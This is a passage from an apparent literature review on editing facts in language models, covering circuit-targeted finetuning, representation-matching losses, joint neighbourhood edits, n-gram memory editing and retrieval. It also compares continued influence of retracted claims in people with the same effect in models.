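In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) changed where in the network the training takes place instead of adding practice questions. Their method, MCircKE, first looks for the circuit that a model uses for a chain of facts, which is the set of connections that contribute most to the answer. For example, it compares the network's activity on a question about the head of state of Fernando Santos's country with its activity on the same question about Lionel Messi's country.

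The method scores each connection by how much the difference in its activity should affect the answer, and keeps several thousand of the highest-scoring ones. It then finetunes only the parts of the network in this circuit, using just the edited fact. The table shows the percentage of MQuAKE's multi-hop questions answered correctly:

| Model | Finetuning (LoRA) | CaKE | MCircKE |
|---|---|---|---|
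| GPT-2 Large | 24.1 | 35.0 | 50.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 25.6 | 40.5 | 49.0 |
| GPT-J | 9.8 | 56.3 | 59.3 |

MCircKE scores much higher than ordinary finetuning, even though it doesn't use extra practice questions. Adding CaKE's practice data to MCircKE lowered its score to 47.3% on GPT-2 Large and hardly changed it on GPT-2 XL.

MCircKE's lead over CaKE shrank from 15 percentage points on the smallest model to 3 on the largest, and all three models are very old. The method also uses each edit's chain of facts to find the circuit. That chain may reveal which consequence will be tested, and ordinary finetuning isn't given this information.

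### Writing a fact for the second step

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* challenges the idea that models need practice in reasoning with a new fact. It points out that many of MQuAKE's two-step questions end with the edited fact, which finetuning has trained the model to output. Such questions made up 241 of the 300 in one test set, and accuracy on them after plain finetuning was 81% to 89%.

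Questions are harder when the new fact is only an intermediate step. For instance, after an edit that makes someone a citizen of Japan, a question might ask for the head of state of that person's country. CaKE did no better than plain finetuning on 213 questions of this kind. CaKE's gains all came from questions whose answers were already in its training text.

The paper proposes a method called LEGIBLE, which adds two terms to ordinary finetuning:

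L = L_LM + w(L_read + L_keep), where L_read = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the new fact, and w sets the weight of the added terms. The vector h is the edited model's internal state at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart". The vector e is the original model's state at the word "Japan" in the neutral sentence "This is about Japan". Reducing L_read makes h more similar to e, so the layers that carry out the second step process the phrase as if it were "Japan". L_keep limits changes to the states for a few other people, so that the edited model doesn't output Japanese citizenship for them too.

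These are the percentages of the 213 questions answered correctly, without written reasoning:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit, questions about the original facts | 54 | 51 | 52 |
| Finetuning | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| CaKE | 27 | 34 | 31 |
| LEGIBLE | 71 | 62 | 63 |

Two further tests support the explanation. After plain finetuning on Qwen2.5, the state at the end of the phrase was still closer to the old country than to the new one in 62% of the questions. Replacing only this state with the one for the new country raised the accuracy of the other methods from 21–28% to about 55%. Inserting the state for the old country or an unrelated one gave an accuracy of at most 20%.

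The old fact can therefore still shape the second step even when the model states the new one. But two-step reasoning can also fail when there is no old fact. In another benchmark, the new facts are about invented people, about whom the model had learned nothing before. Finetuned Llama-3-8B answered 17% of the two-step questions correctly, compared with 49% for LEGIBLE and 67% when the question named the intermediate answer.

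On Qwen2.5, LEGIBLE preserved only 66% of similar facts about other subjects, more than CaKE (39%) but far less than AlphaEdit (at least 93%). Its accuracy on the 213 questions fell from 71% to 50% under stricter scoring, which rejects answers that also name the old answer or the intermediate one.

AlphaEdit answered 46% to 53% of these questions, more than CaKE, although it scored far worse on MQuAKE as a whole. AlphaEdit struggled most when the model had to work out the subject of the edited fact in an earlier step, which fits He and colleagues' findings about layer order.

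### Editing neighboring facts together

Another approach is to edit a fact's consequences along with the fact itself. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, do this with a method called JNO. It uses logical rules to list related facts that should change and others that should stay the same. It then chooses new value vectors for all the changing facts at once, by minimizing

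L = Σᵢ −log P(oᵢ | vᵢ) + α Σᵢ (1 + dᵢ)‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + β Σᵢ<ⱼ sᵢⱼ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

As in ROME, kᵢ is the key for a fact, vᵢ is its new value and W is the original weight matrix. The first term makes each value produce the right new object oᵢ. The second limits how far each value moves, with a larger penalty when dᵢ is high, meaning that the key resembles the key of a fact that should stay the same. The third keeps the values of facts with similar keys close together, since a single matrix can't easily turn nearly identical keys into very different values. The numbers α and β set the strength of the last two terms.

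If the chosen values don't produce the intended answers well enough, JNO rejects the edit. Otherwise it makes the edit the same way as AlphaEdit. The researchers gave the competing methods the same related facts to edit and tested all the methods on 839 edits about popular subjects from RippleEdits. The table shows some of the scores on Llama 3 8B, in percent. SAKE was the best competing method on the reasoning questions.

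| Method | Direct questions | Logical generalization | Reasoning | Unrelated facts about the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 99.2 | 60.5 | 43.2 | 55.7 |
| SAKE | 99.1 | 62.5 | 49.3 | 58.7 |
| JNO without the third term | 95.0 | 61.2 | 47.4 | 68.3 |
| JNO | 96.2 | 72.1 | 58.2 | 72.4 |

Without the third term, JNO did no better than SAKE on logical generalization and reasoning, so its gain depends on coordinating the edits, not just on adding the consequences to the list. The rules that generate the related facts may also produce some of the facts that RippleEdits tests. If so, the scores partly measure how well the model learned those facts directly rather than whether it inferred them.

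### A separate memory for facts

Some newer models store part of their knowledge in a lookup table. Each entry is a vector for a short sequence of tokens (an n-gram), and the model uses that vector whenever the sequence appears in the text. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) changed facts in one such model, LongCat-Flash-Lite, by editing only this table.

Different phrasings of a fact use different entries, so EngramEdit first has the model generate several phrasings. It then works out how the memory's output should change for each one to produce the new answer, and finds the changes to the entries by minimizing

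‖AU − B‖² + Σⱼ λⱼ‖uⱼ‖²

The matrix A records which phrasings use which entries, and B contains the desired changes in output. Each row uⱼ of the matrix U is the change to one entry. The penalty λⱼ is larger for short or common n-grams, because changing their entries would affect more unrelated text.

After EngramEdit applied 2,000 edits from CounterFact, the model gave the new answer to 97.0% of rephrased questions, compared with 67.1% for the best competing method. On MQuAKE, EngramEdit was about as accurate as finetuning when the model answered immediately, but nearly three times as accurate as the best competing method when the model reasoned step by step. Writing out the intermediate answer puts its name into the text, which can activate the edited entries for the next step.

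The rest of the network still contained the old facts. When the researchers switched off the changes for a fact, the model on average went back to favoring the original answer. Switching off the same number of unrelated changes did not have this effect. A model can therefore reason from a new fact while keeping the old one, provided the new fact is active when the model needs it.

### Retrieval

Retrieval also leaves the old fact in place, but it often works better than changing the weights. In *Knowledge Updating?*, the retrieval method SCR outperformed ten editing methods. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how SCR first searches its stored facts for statements similar to the question. The model then checks whether the best match fits the question and, if so, answers with that statement in its prompt.

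One advantage is that retrieval can't damage the network. Ren and colleagues offer an explanation of how small changes to the weights can do so. A layer's activity varies strongly along some directions and hardly at all along others. They compare an edit's effect along direction k with the usual variation there:

Rₖ = √n |cₖ| / σₖ

Here cₖ is the change that the edit causes, and σₖ/√n is the typical size of the signal over n samples. For example, a change of 0.02 would be negligible if the typical size were about 10, but it would be twice the typical size if that were 0.01.

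In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the signal in the strongest direction was more than 100 million times that in the weakest. After 1,000 MEMIT edits, the largest relative changes were mostly in the weak directions. Ren and colleagues don't assume that these directions carry meaning, so the measurements show a possible source of damage but don't prove that it causes the reasoning errors.

Having the new fact in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will use it well. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) combines retrieval with training on examples that reason from edited facts. On Llama 3 8B, this method scored 92.0% on the paper's MQuAKE measure of multi-hop reasoning, compared with 73.6% for AlphaEdit and 65.4% for the prompting method IKE.

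In this comparison, a weight edit did better than a simple prompt. AlphaEdit also scored far above the 10.1% it got on MQuAKE in the tests of CaKE, which shows how much these results depend on the scoring. The new method had an advantage because its training data included 2,000 MQuAKE entries.

When Fu and colleagues left out the training, their system gave the new answer for 55.1% of CounterFact edits, down from 93.6%. The training may mostly have taught the model the expected answer format, since IKE reached 90.4% on the same test without training.

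### Which features have controlled support

Comparisons between whole methods can't show which feature of a correction matters, because the methods differ in too many ways. For example, synthetic document finetuning used about 20 million tokens of text for each fact, while AlphaEdit used a list of sentences. Experiments that change one feature at a time are more informative.

The best-supported feature is having the new fact available while the model reasons. Replacing a single internal state restored the second step of many two-step questions, and switching off edited memory entries brought old answers back. The first result applies to models that answer without writing out their reasoning. When a model does write it out, the text can supply the intermediate answer, as it did for EngramEdit.

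There is also good evidence that presenting a correction in more varied text helps. When Slocum and colleagues widened the range of documents without changing their number, only indirect uses of the fact improved. In EngramEdit, removing the generated phrasings from a simplified version of the method lowered accuracy on rephrased questions from 94.0% to 85.4% on ZsRE, another set of edits, though that test measured recall, not reasoning.

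The evidence that training on a fact's consequences helps is weaker. CaKE's practice text helped only with answers it contained, and JNO outperformed other methods given the same related facts. None of these experiments compares training on consequences with training on an equal amount of other text about the same fact.

The evidence that implanted claims are less fragile when they fit a model's existing knowledge comes mainly from comparing claims about different subjects, such as a golfer's career and the law of gravity. A better experiment would implant the same claim several times and vary how many related facts the documents also change. If fit explains the difference, the inverse cube law of gravity should become less fragile as the documents revise more of the related physics.

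## How far the comparison between people and models holds

People and models are comparable in that both can register a correction and still reason from the old claim. Readers still blamed the gas cylinders after the correction, and the edited model still named Michelle Obama.

In both people and models, the story behind a claim seems to outlast its details. Tian and Rizoiu compare their bushfire results, in which the figure of 183 faded but the arson arrests stayed, with fuzzy-trace theory. According to this theory, people store the gist of a message separately from its exact wording and figures, and remember the gist for longer.

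Corrections also work better on both people and models when they replace the falsehood instead of only denying it. Evidence of arson helped readers of the fire story far more than a plain retraction did, and in *Negation Neglect*, giving models the true answer helped far more than warnings alone.

The two parallels about stories and replacements are weaker than they look. This matters because decades of research on correcting people would be a guide to correcting models if the similarities had a common cause. No correction followed the false bushfire posts, so that experiment shows what fades as training continues, not what survives a retraction. In Johnson and Seifert's study, the students kept the detail longer than the story. After receiving the arson evidence, they still mentioned the paint and gas but mostly stopped using them to explain the fire.

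Replacements also seem to help people and models in different ways. The arson evidence gave readers who already remembered the retraction another explanation for the fire. In *Negation Neglect*, the true answer helped the models learn the correction in the first place.

### What an edited model is missing

Readers of the fire story remember both the original claim and its correction, and can judge the source of each. A weight edit leaves no such record. ROME makes a layer produce a new output for a subject, but nothing in the edited matrix marks that output as a correction or identifies its source. Asking the model directly for the edited fact therefore tests less than the memory questions in the human experiments. A correct reply shows that the model gives the new answer, but not that it could report that the old one was withdrawn. Some readers keep using a claim because they don't believe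 the retraction, but this can't explain why an edited model would do so, since it never received a retraction.

Hase and colleagues describe a problem of missing context. A typical edit pairs the prompt "The Space Needle is in" with the answer "London", without a source, evidence or surrounding conversation. They also suggest that edits may fail for a reason with no obvious counterpart in people, which is that a language model may imitate the many people who wrote its training text rather than hold one set of beliefs. An edit could then change what the model writes when it imitates one person but not another.

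A retraction in conversation is closer to the human case, because the original statement and its retraction both stay in the context. Park and colleagues contrast this with a logic program, which deletes a withdrawn premise and recomputes what follows from the rest. A model, like a reader, has to disregard a statement that is still in the text. But the models in their priority task mostly made the opposite error to continued influence, dropping answers that still had support.

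### When keeping the old fact is reasonable

A reader who accepts that the closet was empty loses one explanation for the fire, whereas a model that accepts that the Space Needle is in London would have to revise much of what it has learned about Seattle. In the classical philosophical theory of belief revision, someone who meets a contradiction should give up the beliefs that explain the least and carry the least information. By that standard, the edit is often the best belief to give up. A well-informed person who heard that the Space Needle was in London would also reject the claim.

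Hase and colleagues point out that developers want a model to accept any edit they make but also to resist false claims from untrustworthy users, and that these aims conflict. Researchers rarely specify which behavior their tests of editing methods are meant to measure, and a model's return to a true old fact counts as a failure only under the first aim. This distinction can't excuse every failure, though, because methods that change the weights also fail on many questions about real changes in the world.

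Many errors also contain no trace of the old claim, including most of the failures that Cohen and colleagues sorted and most of the wrong picks in Tian and Rizoiu's game after correction. Without a baseline model that never saw the claim, researchers can easily blame the claim for such errors. Tian and Rizoiu also tested a model on 14,042 general-knowledge questions and found that its score fell 8.0 percentage points after training on falsehoods about the spleen. The score of a matching model trained on true statements fell only 0.2 points less, so nearly all the loss came from the extra training, whether or not the statements were true. Most editing studies have no such matching model.

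### One edit and several possible worlds

A benchmark needs an answer key, so its builders have to decide what follows from each edit. Hase and colleagues argue that deciding this is often impossible. They describe 12 open problems with the definition of model editing, its benchmarks, and the assumption that models have beliefs to edit.

In one of their examples, someone learns from a reliable source that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both men could be American, both could be Canadian, or both could come from some other country, so it is unclear what nationality an edited model should give for Obama.

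The answer depends on the probabilities the model assigned before the edit. Suppose, for example, that it originally gave a 0.3% chance to both men being American, a 0.1% chance to both being Canadian and practically none to their sharing any other nationality. Once the edit makes them compatriots, only these possibilities remain, and the chance that both are American becomes 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. If the original figures were reversed, it would be 25%. Two models with these reversed figures should therefore give opposite answers after the same edit, even though both had given the usual nationalities a probability above 99%.

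Other knowledge doesn't settle which original fact is wrong. Obama was president of the United States and Trudeau was prime minister of Canada, so it is hard to believe that Obama isn't American or that Trudeau isn't Canadian. Both facts could also be right if one of the men has two nationalities.

If a study measures continued influence by counting original answers, it would treat the model's answer that Obama is American as a trace of the old fact. But that answer may equally be the best conclusion from the new fact.

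Hase and colleagues use a puzzle about ravens to explain the dependence on earlier beliefs. Suppose every raven seen so far is black and only one object remains unseen. If that object is a green apple, all ravens are black. If billions of objects remain unseen instead, a green apple is almost no evidence about ravens. People with different ideas of how much is still unseen can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same apple. Researchers would therefore need to know an edited model's background beliefs to judge whether it has drawn the right conclusion, but Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that had checked them.

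Many consequences are also only probable. If biologists discover a new vertebrate species, most people won't know how likely it is to be venomous, and experts could reasonably disagree.

### A test against an ideal reasoner

Hase and colleagues built an artificial world so they could check probable consequences against known answers. They took people, places and other entities from Wikidata and wrote rules linking some of their properties, such as where people studied and what they do for a living. They then generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about this world and used them to train a small model, with 83 million parameters, from scratch.

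They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences. It serves as an ideal reasoner, which starts with probabilities based on the sentences and updates them when it receives an edit. For a person s, it calculates the probability of an occupation o as

P(o | s) = Σᵤ P(o | u) P(u | s)

where u stands for each place the person might have studied. P(u | s) is the probability that s studied there, and P(o | u) is how common the occupation is among people who did.

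In one test, an edit changes Grace Stone Coates's university to San Salvador University. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reasoner is now 95% sure of the new university and gives the old one 5%. If 60% of people from the new university and 5% from the old one are politicians, the probability that Coates is a politician is 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 57%. In the actual test, her most likely occupation changed from Hollywood producer to politician.

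The language model learned the new university but did not change the occupation to match. Across all the edits that should have changed a linked property, it gave the edited fact correctly every time but the new linked property only 1% of the time. Before the edits, it gave the right linked property in 97% of these cases.

This seems to be a very clear case of a model stating a new fact without reasoning from it. However, the ideal reasoner is unusual because its formula makes Coates's occupation depend only on where she studied, giving no separate weight to what the training text said about her occupation. That is right for the artificial world, where the sentences about someone's job were generated from the jobs of people who had studied at the same place. In the real world, someone who had often read that Coates was a producer would have good reason to keep believing it after learning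 that she went to a different university.

The 1% figure also doesn't measure how many of the wrong answers were the old ones. Hase and colleagues tested one editing method, a form of LoRA finetuning, on a very small model, and they note that a larger model might do better.

### Restricting tests to strict consequences

Benchmark builders can answer much of this by leaving out disputable or probable consequences and asking only about those that must follow. If Nicholas Carminowe is Prince's sibling, then Prince is Carminowe's sibling, whatever other information the model contains. Models fail many questions of this kind too, so the problem of possible worlds can't explain all the poor results.

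Few consequences follow from an edit alone. If London becomes the capital of France, the river through the French capital is the Thames only if London is still on the Thames. The answers in multi-hop benchmarks rely on the assumption that every unedited fact stays the same. This is a sensible convention, but it isn't part of the edit, and a model that changed something else instead wouldn't be contradicting itself. Real updates are easier to score because we can check what else changed.

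The restriction also makes the tests less like those given to people. No answer to "What could have caused the explosions?" follows strictly from the messages about the fire. Laurent and colleagues compared readers' answers with those of people who had never read the claim, so they didn't need to know how plausible the gas cylinders should seem after the retraction.

A never-exposed baseline can therefore largely replace an answer key. If editing studies had such a baseline, they could use open questions about probable consequences and check whether the edited model gives the old answers more often than the baseline does. Without it, they have to rely on questions with a single right answer, which are the least like those in the fire story.

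### Human memory experiments run on models

Researchers have adapted several other memory experiments for language models. Tests of proactive interference, in which older information makes newer information harder to recall, are the closest to continued influence. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of text that repeatedly changed the values of up to 46 categories. For instance, the value for "visual art" might change from Pollock to Basquiat and then to seascape. The models had to give the latest value for each category.

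The models' accuracy fell steadily toward zero as the number of updates grew, mostly because they gave earlier values. In the human studies that Wang and Sun cite, performance worsens at first but then levels off. People also benefit from being told to disregard earlier items, while similar instructions hardly helped the models.

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, used the same kind of stream but asked 39 models for either the first or the latest value. With three values per category, accuracy was about 94% for both questions. With 300 values, it was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. Every model did better when asked for the first value. People who learn pairs of items usually show the opposite pattern, in which new information disrupts the old, although this depends on the experiment.

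When the models failed to give the latest value, 56.1% of the errors were earlier values from the same category and 42.5% were missing answers. Old content is therefore much more common in these errors than in the errors of edited models.

However, an update differs from a retraction because each old value was correct when the model received it. A single correction also leaves only two competing values, and the models seldom failed even with three. The difference from people also varies between models. On a scale that runs to about 188, OpenAI's o1 scored 186 for recalling first values and 22 for recalling the latest ones, while Claude-4.5-opus scored 178 and 170.

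Ding adapted an experiment on sentences that readers first misunderstand, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." Readers first think the man hunted the deer, and have to give up that reading when they reach "ran". In the original study, participants then completed a fragment such as "While the nurse washed", and the abandoned reading still influenced what they wrote. They gave the verb an object 33.6% of the time, compared with 29.1% after a version with a comma that prevented the misreading.

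The same comparison gave the opposite result in most of the Llama and Qwen models. Llama-3.1-70B used an object 17.6 percentage points less often after the sentence without a comma than after the one with it. The models had copied the missing comma and written misleading sentences, which made up as much as 29% of the completions. People had answered aloud, so their answers had no punctuation. When Ding excluded these completions, all 12 models showed the same pattern as people.

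The abandoned reading does seem to persist in models, but the raw measure used with people would not have shown it. Another of Ding's results suggests that different tests may not measure the same thing. Like people, models often wrongly answered yes when asked whether the man had hunted the deer, but the sentences that most often led to this mistake were not the ones that most influenced later completions.

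In other experiments, the models made too few mistakes for a useful comparison with people. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) tested seven effects known from human memory, mainly on GPT-4. Like people, GPT-4 made more mistakes when facts shared a person or place. It also falsely recognized 11.4% of unseen words closely related to a list it had been given, compared with 5.3% of other unseen words. In another test, it remembered every word in a list, so the test couldn't have detected whether a word's position affected recall, as it does in people. Chattaraj and Raj found large order effects in longer streams.

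*Negation-Induced Forgetting in LLMs* (Capuano, Boschert and Kaup, 2025) tested whether language models, like people, recall something less well after denying it. People who correctly answer no to a false statement about a story later remember that part of the story less well than parts they confirmed. ChatGPT-3.5 showed the same effect, GPT-4o-mini showed at most a slight one, and Llama-3-70B showed none. The two newer models forgot very little of the story, which may have hidden the effect.

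Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, found a closer match between people and models. They studied the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as more truthful if they have encountered it before. The effect appeared in both 1,000 human participants and 1,000 participants simulated with GPT-3, though the published version, *Large language models respond to influence like humans*, reports that the model's results varied more from statement to statement.

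Griffin and colleagues couldn't present the statements in one prompt and test the model in another, because GPT-3 keeps nothing between prompts. They decided against finetuning it on the statements, which they thought would be more like learning facts at school than like reading them in an experiment. By the same reasoning, a retraction in conversation matches the fire story better than training on a correction, which is more like relearning a fact.

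Repeated runs of a model are also a poor substitute for a group of people. In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) repeated 14 psychology studies with GPT-3.5. They couldn't analyze six, because the model gave nearly the same answer every time to questions on which people differ. Three of the other eight produced the original result. An effect size such as Cohen's d depends on how much people's answers vary, so it can't be compared directly with a figure from near-identical runs.

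### The fire story and its counterparts

The table shows the nearest counterpart to each part of the fire story's design in studies of models.

| Part of the design | People reading the fire story | Editing | Further training | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | A message that the closet held paint and gas cylinders | The old fact from the original training, usually true | False statements that researchers add to the training data | A statement in the prompt, such as "B has priority" |
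| Retraction | A later message that the closet was empty | A change to the weights, or a new fact supplied from memory or in the prompt | Training on true statements, or warnings within the false documents | A later message that withdraws or corrects the statement |
| Memory check | Questions about the closet and the second police message | A direct question about the edited fact | A direct question, or a choice between the true and false answers | Usually none, though both statements remain in the context |
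| Inference test | Questions such as "What could have caused the explosions?" | Multi-hop and other downstream questions | A game or written briefing that depends on the fact | The original question asked again, or the probability of the old value |
| Baseline | Readers who never saw the claim | Usually none, since the unedited model has already learned the old fact | A matching model trained on true statements | The same model with a prompt that leaves out the claim |
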